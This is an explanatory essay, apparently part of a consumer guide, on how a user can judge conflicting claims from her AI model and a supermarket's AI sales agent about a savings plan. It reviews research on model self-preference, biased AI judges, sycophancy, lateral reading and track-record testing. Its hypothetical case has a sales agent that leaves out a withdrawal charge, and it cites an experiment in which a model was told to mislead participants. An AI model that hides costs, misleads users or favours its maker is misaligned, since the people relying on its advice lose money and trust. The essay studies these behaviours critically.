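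Giving so much weight to motives makes sense when the danger is a hidden aim, but less so when it is a mistake. If an honest assistant has misread the conversation and the plan has no withdrawal charge, Joan could lose a good plan by trusting the assistant.

### Whose interests an AI system's words carry

An AI system earns no commission, so the interests that matter are mostly those of the company behind it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on systems that users reasonably treat as speaking for an organisation. It cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the website.

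Joan can likewise treat the agent's words as the supermarket's, whatever the law is in her own country. The supermarket profits if she opens the plan, but if it has to answer for what its agent tells her, it has some reason to keep the agent's specific statements true. The assistant's provider has a less direct interest. It gains if she keeps using the assistant, and it may have advertising or referral deals, but it probably earns the same whether or not she opens this plan.

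A company's interests can influence a model's answers through training or a system prompt, and may also do so less deliberately, through the model's name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries to eight widely used models. In the basic task, a model was given a list of good and bad words, such as "peace" and "agony", and had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. Its score was how often it gave its own name to a good word or the rival's name to a bad one, so a model with no preference would score about 50 per cent. When queried through their own public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87 and 98 per cent.

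GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the researchers repeated the test through OpenAI's developer interface, where it scored 51 and 53 per cent. This is probably because only the website's system prompt tells the model it is ChatGPT. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0.

This accident allowed the researchers to assign identities, true or false, with a single line in the system prompt. The preference followed the assigned name, as these results for GPT-4o show:

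| Preference measured | Score as "ChatGPT" | Score as the rival model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT over Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT over Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) over Sundar Pichai (Google) | 38% | 9% |
| Sam Altman over Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 80% | 67% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for its own name changed less consistently. Under a false identity, it preferred Claude to its own name but was roughly even between its own name and GPT. In four families of downloadable models (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral), the preference also weakened or reversed under a false identity. Preferences for chief executives depended less on the assigned name. Even as "ChatGPT", GPT-4o favoured Google's chief executive over OpenAI's, perhaps because the public opinion of these people recorded in the training text has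 more influence than the assigned name.

Lehr and colleagues then tested whether the preference affects advice. Posing as managers, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another, a security product built on one of the models, and the safety of a hospital chatbot. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the model gave higher ratings to the option that matched its assigned identity. For example, when assigned the identity "ChatGPT", GPT-4o rated the hospital chatbot's safety at 4.77 out of 7 if it ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When assigned the identity "Gemini", it rated the GPT version at 4.57 and the Gemini version at 5.12. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference.

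Most of these gaps were smaller than the last one, often under a quarter of a point. The researchers consider them large because the models' ratings vary so little from one run to the next. But a person reading a single answer would hardly notice a difference that small, and it would matter mainly when two options were nearly equal.

The researchers also told models that they were "Kingo", an invented system from an invented company called Ramp AI, and the models then favoured Ramp AI. A supermarket's system prompt might therefore tilt its agent's answers towards the supermarket just by giving the agent a name and an employer. This is a guess, since the experiments did not include a shop's agent.

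### How much of this is bias

A model that rates its own work highly may be right. To account for this, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had three trained people rate each of 5,364 answers from nine models, then checked whether the models scored their own answers higher than the human ratings would predict. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and they also favoured answers by other models from the same company. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and the small Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than the human ratings would predict.

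Another innocent explanation is that a model that gets a hard question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer more or less by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge chooses the other model's answer just as often, the cause isn't self-preference. On average, this kind of uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, however. For example, on one set of open-ended questions, Google's Gemma 2 9B chose its own worse answer 43.5 per cent of the time, 22.9 percentage points more often than it chose comparable answers from other models. The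 models in this study were mostly from GPT-4o's generation or older.

Two studies from 2026 used newer models and looked at labels. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each model chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so none could recognise its own writing style when all ten then rated the sets from 1 to 7. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average ratings. But this advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

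Then the researchers added labels, some of them false. The same set scored 0.43 points higher on average when labeled "your own selection" than when labeled "another language model", regardless of which model had chosen it. All ten judges favored the "own" label. Most of them raised their ratings for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for the other model's work. When the models rated research proposals on a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points but slightly lowered the feasibility score.

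*Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) found no such tilt with brand names. ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 graded plans for defending a computer network on a six-point scale. The researchers swapped the names, so Claude, for example, saw ChatGPT's plan under the name Claude. Two models graded the plan carrying their own name a little higher than they had graded it unnamed, two graded it a little lower, and the average change was zero. These results hardly support the moderate self-preference mentioned in the paper's introduction.

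The two findings may be compatible. The phrase "your own selection" directly identifies the model's own item, but a brand name does so only if the model connects the name with itself, which GPT-4o did not reliably do without a system prompt. An assistant on its provider's website usually has such a prompt, so Joan's assistant is probably more like the models that could identify themselves.

Even so, the studies give the agent's charge only limited support. They show a small bias, mostly when models judge their own work, other AI systems or products built on them. Joan asked about a savings plan, which her assistant's provider doesn't sell as far as she knows. The studies would support the charge more strongly if she had asked whether to switch to a rival chatbot. The supermarket may even have built its agent on a model from the assistant's provider, and neither system would necessarily be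 able to tell her.

Malacaria and Zhang found a much larger effect from a different kind of label. When they labelled a deliberately poor plan "optimal defender", its average grade rose from 1.76 to 3.44. If a sales page calls a product "our best-value plan" and Joan pastes that in with the terms, the phrase could affect her assistant's verdict more than any bias toward its provider. She can easily guard against this by deleting such phrases before she asks.

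### When ChatGPT chose Musk over Altman

In August 2025, Elon Musk posted a one-word answer from ChatGPT that named him as more trustworthy than Sam Altman. Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Musk's company makes the rival assistant Grok. At first sight, this resembles the case of the criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement, because a source spoke against its own side, which should lead people to believe it.

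The criminal's argument was persuasive because he seemed to know it would hurt his own interests and made it anyway. ChatGPT had nothing to lose. OpenAI did, but it had not chosen the word ChatGPT gave. The answer does suggest that OpenAI had not trained its model to favour its chief executive every time. That fits with GPT-4o's preference for Pichai over Altman in the word test, though that test did not include Musk. The answer is weak evidence of Musk's or Altman's honesty, because a model's answers about public figures come largely from what other people have written about them.

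Requiring a model to name one of two people makes its answer weaker still, because it must choose even when it has almost no basis for doing so, and trivial features of the question can then decide. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) asked two models, 50 times each, to choose among four meaningless labels, such as ZK and QT, in changing orders. One model tended to choose the same label, and the other tended to choose the same position in the list. If a model tends to choose the first name it reads, swapping "Musk" and "Altman" in the question could change the answer.

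Readers of the post also saw only one answer, and the person who posted it had an interest in the result. If ChatGPT named Musk in 30 per cent of new conversations (an invented figure), someone who asked five times would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one answer that named him (1 − 0.7⁵). There is no evidence that Musk asked repeatedly, but a single screenshot can't rule it out. It also can't show whether earlier conversations or personal settings influenced the reply.

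If ChatGPT had answered "Altman", Musk could have called that corporate loyalty, with just as little evidence. Testing for bias would require asking the question many times in new conversations, putting each name first half the time and allowing "neither" as an answer. Even then, a reason would be more useful than a name because readers could check it.

### How people choose among AI advisers

People choosing between AI advisers may consider other things before the companies' interests. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied what else might attract people to an adviser. Their 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, first filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots, and chose which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision.

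One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a work presentation. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the first bot recommended the party because being there shows care. The second recommended it because keeping the commitment would strengthen the participant's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overstretching yourself. So the first bot matched the participant's values in both its decision and its reasons, the second only in its decision, and the third only in its reasons.

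Participants chose the bot that matched only their reasons 40 per cent of the time, the full match 31 per cent and the bot that matched only their decision 29 per cent. This might mean that people like an adviser who shares their values but challenges their plans. However, the researchers inferred the "matching" decision from the questionnaire and did not ask participants what they would do. Someone who values friendship may still want to stay at home and work, in which case the bot that matched only their reasons was agreeing with their plan.

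The preference also depended on what the bot was for. When participants considered the same bots for new tasks, the bot that matched only their reasons lost its lead, and no bot was clearly ahead. Participants rejected every bot in 12 per cent of choices when the task was to consult one, 27 per cent when it was to let one draft a message, and 38 per cent when it was to let one act for them.

The dilemmas in the study had no correct answer, and nobody stood to earn money from the advice. But if people are drawn to reasons that appeal to their own values, a sales agent can easily supply them. Suppose Joan mentions that she is saving for her daughter, and the agent starts to talk about security for the family. That might make the agent more appealing without telling her anything about the withdrawal charge. The participants were reluctant to let a bot act for them, which seems sensible here.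 Joan can listen to the agent's case for the plan without letting it open the account.

### Questions to ask about each accuser

For Joan's two systems, the most useful questions about credibility have fairly clear answers:

| Question | The assistant | The supermarket's agent |
|---|---|---|
| What does its company gain if Joan believes it? | Probably little from this decision, though its provider benefits if she keeps relying on it | A sale tonight |
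| Is it in a position to know? | It has general knowledge of savings plans and the conversation she pasted | It may have the plan's full terms, but it can't see the assistant's instructions |
| Is it judging its own company's product or a competitor's? | Neither, unless its provider earns money from another savings plan | It is defending a product its company sells |
| Has it said anything that could cost its company money? | No, since criticising a supermarket's plan costs the provider nothing | No, though admitting to the withdrawal charge would count |

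The answers favour the assistant, but not overwhelmingly. They give Joan a reason to start out more suspicious of the agent, as in the earlier example, where the accusations still left a lot of doubt about the assistant. A motive also doesn't prove misconduct, because supermarkets make money from good savings plans as well as bad ones.

Joan should change her estimate if the interests turn out to differ. If the assistant had followed its warning with a link to a particular bank, for example, she would want to know whether that bank pays the provider for new customers. She can ask the assistant, but it may not have that information, so the provider's published terms are a better place to look.

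The agent can still be useful, because it probably has access to the plan's terms. Joan can ask it whether the plan charges for early withdrawals, and how much. If it says yes, she has good reason to believe it, since the supermarket has nothing obvious to gain from inventing a charge on its own plan. If it says no, she again has only a denial and must read the terms, but she should keep a screenshot of the answer in case she needs to complain later.

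## Checking the claim outside both systems

Whatever the agent says about the withdrawal charge, Joan will have only the supermarket's word for it, and the assistant had only a pasted conversation to work from. To learn more, she has to look outside both chats. Professional fact-checkers do much the same with an unfamiliar website. They leave it almost at once to see what others say about it and read it closely only afterwards, a habit researchers call lateral reading.

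### How fact-checkers read

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people judge live websites while thinking aloud: ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. In one task, they had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying on the websites of two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional organisation of pediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members, broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

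Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable than the College's. Half the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60 per cent of the students chose the College's. The researchers also scored each person's description of the College's site from 0 (wrong) to 2 (specific and correct). The fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16.

The students liked the College's layout, official-sounding name and lack of advertisements, and nine of them never left the site. Seven of the ten historians remarked on the references at the foot of the College's article, most of which led to real journals. One fact-checker looked at the page for eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name, and had an accurate picture of it in under two minutes.

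Another task used minimumwage.com, which argues against raising the minimum wage and belongs to a self-described nonpartisan research organisation. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels is behind both. All ten fact-checkers discovered this, in about three and a half minutes on average. Six historians and 40 per cent of the students also did, but took about twice as long. One historian had the right idea but typed the site's name as ordinary words, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. One fact-checker skipped the first four results of her search and opened the fifth, an example of click restraint, which means looking over the results before choosing one.

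Ten fact-checkers is a small group, and lateral reading should work best on organisations that hide or play down what they are, as those in both tasks did. But Joan is also dealing with a seller that may be hiding something. If she rereads the agent's messages or asks it to justify itself, she is doing what the historians did when they studied the College's references.

### Teaching the method to other people

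In two online experiments reported in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) asked 5,387 British adults to each judge whether the science in one Facebook post was valid. Participants could search the web first. Some saw a very short lesson in a pop-up, which recommended lateral reading and click restraint. Others learned that a correct answer would double their fee of 70 pence.

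In the second experiment, where few participants knew the sources, 64.6 per cent of people with neither the pop-up nor the bonus judged the post correctly. The figure was 66.2 per cent with the pop-up alone, 71.2 with the bonus alone and 72.9 with both. The pop-up's 1.6-point gain could easily be due to chance, although the pop-up slightly improved a finer measure that accounted for how sure people were. In the first experiment, which included well-known sources, the pop-up made no difference to the share of correct answers. People spent a median of 11 seconds on the pop-up, so a large effect would have been surprising.

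The pop-up made people more likely to report using the techniques, but mostly on sources they didn't know. In the first experiment, 20 per cent of those who saw it used both techniques on a post from an unknown source, compared with 6.7 per cent when they trusted the source. Joan may likewise be more likely to check the supermarket's agent than her own assistant.

Proper teaching seems to do more. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to judge sources and found an average improvement of 0.42 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 66 per cent of untrained people. Lateral reading had the largest effect of the four approaches compared. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small harm (−0.33) to a very large benefit (1.17).

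The benefit may not last, either. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a trial with 2,666 German adults, found small improvements, some of them too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, the untrained group had also improved, and the difference was gone. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) reports that short lessons had no long-term effect on 459 Swedish upper secondary students. The lack of a lasting effect is less of a problem for Joan than for schools, because she only needs to do this once, tonight.

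### When searching misleads

Searching can also make people believe false things. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, with or without encouragement to search online first. In the first experiment, encouragement made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true. In the last, which required a Google search, the increase was 10.7 points.

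In the second experiment, the same people judged an article before and after they searched. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. Waiting didn't help much, since the effect was about as large for articles three to six months old.

The likely cause is a data void, a subject on which a search engine finds little except unreliable pages. One of the false articles warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63 per cent returned at least one unreliable site, while none of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered" did. Across all the false articles, 77 per cent of searches that copied the headline or web address returned an unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. When the article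 itself was excluded from the results, the figures were 57 and 18 per cent.

Participants whose results came only from highly reliable sites were no more likely to believe the false articles than people who hadn't searched. They may have already differed from the other participants, so this doesn't prove that better results would have protected everyone. Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 15 points in the last experiment, though by much less when they had already given an opinion.

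These findings are an objection to telling people to "look it up", but a weaker one to the fact-checkers' method. The fact-checkers searched for the organisation behind a page, while someone who pastes in a headline is searching for more of the same claim. In the German trial, one group was taught to investigate the source and another to search for the claim, and there was no sign that either lesson backfired.

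Joan could easily create a data void herself by searching for the plan's name. If the supermarket calls it the "Nest Egg Booster" and nobody else uses that name, she will mostly find the supermarket's own pages, and perhaps sites that earn commission by promoting the plan. She will learn more by searching for "three-year savings early withdrawal charge" or for the bank that will hold her money. She should reword the agent's accusation too, because if she pastes in "assistants disparage other companies' products", she will find people who think so. She should also scroll past any AI-written summary above the results, particularly if the company that runs the search engine also makes her assistant.

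### Which record bears on which charge

Because a company is responsible for each system, lateral reading about an AI system mostly means researching that company. Joan can find the operator's name in the chat window or the privacy notice, then search for it with a word such as "complaint", "regulator" or "fine". She should do the same for her assistant's provider. These searches may turn up several kinds of public record, which are useful for different questions.

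| Record | What it can help to settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The product's terms | What the plan costs and when the charges apply | Why the agent didn't mention a charge |
| The provider's terms and advertising policy | Whether the provider admits to taking money for adverts, links or referrals | Whether it keeps to the policy, and any deals it hasn't published |
| A system card, the report that a developer publishes about a model's tests and known faults | Whether the developer tested for deception or sycophancy, and what it found | How the model behaves under a shop's instructions |
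| An independent evaluation | How often a model showed some fault, such as favouring its maker, under test conditions | Whether a newer version, or the same model with another system prompt, has that fault |
| A regulator's or tribunal's finding | Whether an authority has established that the company misled people | Anything that no authority has investigated |
| An incident database, a public collection of reported AI failures | Whether other people have reported something similar | How common the problem is, since popular systems attract more reports |

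System cards are easy to misread in a case like Joan's, because the supermarket may have built its agent on a model with an excellent card and then instructed the agent not to mention charges. The supermarket also may not disclose which model it uses.

Finding nothing is weak evidence, especially about a new product. Regulators take months or years to reach a finding, and a customer who never notices a charge won't report it. An empty search reassures Joan more about a system millions have used for years than about one the supermarket launched last month.

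None of these records can show what happened in one private conversation. If a model flattered users in 5 per cent of a tester's conversations, Joan still can't know from that whether it flattered her. Only the transcript shows what each system wrote, so she should save both conversations before closing the windows. The transcript doesn't show the system prompt, which the supermarket has. An investigator might be able to obtain it, but not by midnight.

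### What Joan finds

Joan opens a new tab and finds the plan's terms on the supermarket's website, without using a link from either chat. The terms are the best evidence of what the plan charges, because they are part of the contract she would be accepting. An outside website might have an old version or a mistake. Checking the terms isn't strictly lateral reading, since the supermarket wrote them.

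She searches the page for "withdraw". Clause 4 (invented, like the rest of the case) sets a charge of 180 days' interest for taking money out before the three years are up. On £8,000 at 5 per cent, that comes to about £197. She then searches the saved conversation for "withdraw" and "charge" and finds that the agent never mentioned it, so the assistant was right on this point.

The plan's web page gives no closing date, and the terms let the supermarket end the offer at any time, so it remains unclear whether the deadline is real.

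She also checks the agent's charge against her assistant. In its advertising policy, the provider discloses that it sells adverts beside some answers and promises that advertisers cannot influence the answers. So the provider has the kind of commercial interest the agent described, but nothing connects that interest to this reply.

Joan also makes a useful check that neither system suggested. The terms name the bank that will hold the money, and she finds it on the Financial Conduct Authority's public register of firms authorised in Britain. If the bank had been missing, that would have been a more serious problem than the withdrawal charge.

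The plan may still be a good one despite the charge. Suppose she could instead get 3.5 per cent from an account that allows withdrawals at any time. Ignoring compound interest, the plan would earn her £400 a year and the other account £280. If she leaves the money alone for three years, she never pays the charge and the plan earns her more. If she withdraws early, she needs to have held the plan for about 20 months for the extra £120 a year to cover the charge.

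She found that the agent left out a charge that would cost her about £197 if she needed the money early. That is a narrower claim than either accusation. As in the earlier example, it gives her good reason to suspect the agent more than the assistant, but it doesn't show whether anyone told the agent to leave the charge out.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

Joan had to find the terms herself, but an AI system's answer can make checking easier or harder. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions along with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. This is how often people submitted the same answer as Theta:

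| What came with the answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, but most of the protection disappeared when an explanation came too. That is a little discouraging, because most chatbots give both. (People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

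Contradictions also helped. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 430 million for South America and 213 million for Brazil. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it didn't. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect other features of those three questions. Still, Joan can look for contradictions without leaving the chat.

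The benefit of sources depended partly on people opening them. Kim and colleagues found that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and people opened at least one link for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link ended up with the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who ignored the links, though this may be because more careful people click more. Most people still gave the wrong answer even with good sources open.

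People report more checking than the click counts show. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95 per cent said they checked its answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. Looking at the AI's own sources was among the most common methods reported, and comparing several chatbots was among the least common. "Some of the time" could mean once a month, so the survey and the click counts needn't conflict.

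Opening a link helps only if the page supports the claim. Kim and colleagues had checked their sources beforehand and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate, so their result shows the effect of good links. They also cite an earlier evaluation of AI search engines that found frequent inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed links to websites that didn't exist. A link can also lead to a real page that doesn't contain the claim, and a user who only counts the links will miss this, as the historians did with the College's references.

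### When a checking aid is worth the effort

A checking aid helps when using it to check an answer takes less effort than working out the answer alone. A completed sudoku, for example, takes only a minute or two to check, however long it took to solve. But if an assistant writes six paragraphs on why a savings plan is unsuitable, checking every step may take Joan longer than comparing two accounts herself. She will probably do neither and go by how convincing the explanation sounds. Blanchard and colleagues explain the results for Theta by saying that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

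The check also has to be worth making at all. If p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that the check would reveal this, and L what the user would lose by acting on the error, then checking pays when

p × d × L > the cost of checking.

Suppose that before opening the terms Joan thought it 50 per cent likely that the plan had an undisclosed charge of £197, and 40 per cent likely that she would need the money early. Her expected loss was 0.5 × 0.4 × £197, or about £39. If reading the terms was certain to reveal the charge in time for her to avoid it, ten minutes' reading was well worth it. Somebody judging a stranger's Facebook post loses almost nothing by being wrong, which may be why, in Panizza and colleagues' experiment, a 70 pence bonus improved accuracy more than advice on how to check did.

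Designers can make checking easier by putting the evidence next to the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. For each claim, participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, and 64 per cent opened both every time. Only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies that used links to outside pages, people clicked only 10 to 28 per cent of the time.

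The comparison isn't quite fair, because participants in this experiment had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Checking was the whole task, and the evidence was the obvious place to look. Explanations again seemed to take the place of checking. Of the participants who saw no real explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that got one. But explanations didn't make people significantly more likely to accept a wrong verdict. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4 per cent of the time when it was right and 35.7 per cent when it was wrong. Having the documents at hand may have kept the explanations from misleading people, but the experiment can't confirm that because every participant had them.

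The participants also wanted to know where the evidence came from, which the researchers had deliberately left out. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. A sales agent can also supply statistics, so a design that displays evidence should name the source and link to the full document.

Joan can get some of the same benefit from an ordinary chatbot by asking it to quote the exact sentence its claim is based on. To check "The plan has hidden costs", she would have to read all the terms, but she can check a quotation from clause 4 in seconds. She can search the terms for it in her browser, then read the surrounding sentences in case the quotation leaves out an exception. If the sentence isn't there, the system has misquoted the terms or invented the sentence, which she can discover without judging anyone's motives.

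## Testing how often each system is right

Clause 4 settled only one fact about one plan. To decide which system to believe about things she hasn't looked up, Joan needs each system's track record, meaning how often it has been right on questions with known answers.

A novice can see that an expert was right without following the expert's reasoning, as in Goldman's example of the eclipse. But track records are hard to get and assess. Huang, in *Track Records*, gives the two usual reasons: laypeople seldom have access to what an expert said in the past, and they lack the knowledge to judge whether it was right. A record can also mislead, because a top scientist who takes on only very difficult questions may have a poor one.

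The first obstacle nearly disappears with AI systems, because Joan can create a track record by asking them questions. The second remains, because she must be able to tell which answers are right.

### What people learn from an adviser's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments on whether people pick up an adviser's record from talking to it. Participants first answered 30 hard questions, each with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked whether the water in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. (It falls.)

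Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. This is how often people ended up with the adviser's answer to the fifth question:

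| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversations | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI advisers | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human advisers | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

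The analyses of the four experiments covered 123, 128, 420 and 386 people. In the third, only 203 of the 420 had conversations, and the others saw a one-line hint. In the fourth, 263 people took advice and the rest gave it.

The first two experiments ended with a question the participant had been very unsure about, which helps to explain the high figures. The third ended with the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. With feedback, people followed the previously helpful model 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. They had learned which adviser to trust, but that trust led most of those advised by the helpful model to give up a right answer.

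Without feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded 48 per cent and the previously helpful one 38 per cent. That gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers. There is also no sign that a model's record made people more careful.

Participants had noticed some of the errors. In the earlier conversations without feedback, the model persuaded them 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. Yet people who had resisted its false claims were no warier of it on the last question. The researchers suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If that is right, Joan should write down each system's errors, because she can't count on a vague sense that it got something wrong to protect her.

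The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 65 per cent. The human advisers were other participants, who argued for randomly assigned answers they often disagreed with, so the result doesn't show how the AI would compare with a qualified financial adviser. The first conversation is more useful for Joan, because no adviser had a record yet. When the adviser disagreed with them in that conversation, 83 per cent of people accepted the AI's answer and 50 per cent accepted the human's. Trust in the AI started high and fell mainly when people saw evidence of errors.

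The first three experiments used students at one American university, and nobody earned more for being right. Each experiment used a single model, either GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, and all five conversations were in one session. Participants also got better feedback than most people do, because it was immediate and they had little reason to doubt it.

Other research is more encouraging about learning without feedback. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments with 360 people, who judged which of two boxes held more dots or when historical events had happened. After getting to know two computerised advisers, participants chose which one to consult. Even without feedback, they could tell accurate from inaccurate advice to some extent, but they also leaned towards advisers who agreed with them. When one adviser was more accurate and the other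 more agreeable, people with feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while choices varied widely among people without it.

How often the adviser agrees with the user may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results. If Joan is right more than half the time, an accurate adviser will tend to agree with her more often than a poor one, so agreement is a rough guide to accuracy. The four conversation experiments removed this clue by having the adviser agree with each participant on exactly half of the early questions. A sycophantic assistant makes the clue misleading by agreeing with her whether or not she is right.

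### A small test at home

Joan can supply the missing feedback herself:

1. She writes the questions and finds the answers before asking either system, using pages that neither company controls. The questions should be about savings, since a system that is good at history may be bad at interest calculations.
2. She prefers questions with many possible answers, such as "What does a charge of 90 days' interest come to on £5,000 at 4 per cent?" (about £49). On a yes-or-no question, a system that guesses is right half the time.
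3. She puts each question to both systems in the same words, in a new conversation each time. She doesn't mention the dispute or hint at the answer.
4. She asks for a short answer and marks it before reading any explanation. In the third experiment above, conversations persuaded people 42 per cent of the time and bare hints only 17 per cent.
5. She counts "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer.

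If the supermarket's agent will discuss only the supermarket's products, the user can ask both systems about the supermarket's other accounts and check their answers against the published terms.

She shouldn't let whichever system is ahead mark the answers to later questions, because its rival would then lose points for disagreeing with it. Huang found a related problem in a computer model of scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads. Even when track records were public and perfectly accurate, scientists who adopted the views of those with the best records settled too early on a few people's opinions. As a group, they became less accurate and worse at recognising the real experts than scientists who relied on their own evidence.

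### How many questions are enough

Suppose system A is right 90 per cent of the time and system B 70 per cent. If their errors are independent, the chance that B ties with A or beats it on n questions is

P(B ≥ A) = Σ P(A gets k right) × P(B gets at least k right), for k from 0 to n.

| Questions | Chance that the worse system ties or wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 50 | under 1% |

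With ten questions, the worse system has about a 12 per cent chance of tying and a 7 per cent chance of winning outright, which together make up the 19 per cent. The two systems' errors probably aren't independent, because some questions are hard for every model. If B misses every question A misses, plus another 20 per cent of all questions, it can never win, and it ties on ten questions only if none of those extra ones comes up. The chance of that is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

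A 20-point difference is large, though. If two systems are right 90 and 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors, the worse one scores at least as well as the better one in about 27 per cent of fifty-question tests. A home test can expose a bad system but will seldom show which of two good ones is better. Even a system that is right only 75 per cent of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of getting ten out of ten, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks.

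The same model may also give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer on 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of repeats. If the result depends on one answer, Joan should ask that question again.

### Accurate except where it matters

A high score wouldn't show good faith. An agent that is honest about everything except the plan it was told to sell could get 49 out of 50, and its one error would look like an ordinary mistake. Even participants who learned that their adviser was always wrong couldn't tell why. In the first conversation experiment, they rated honest error and deliberate instruction as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them.

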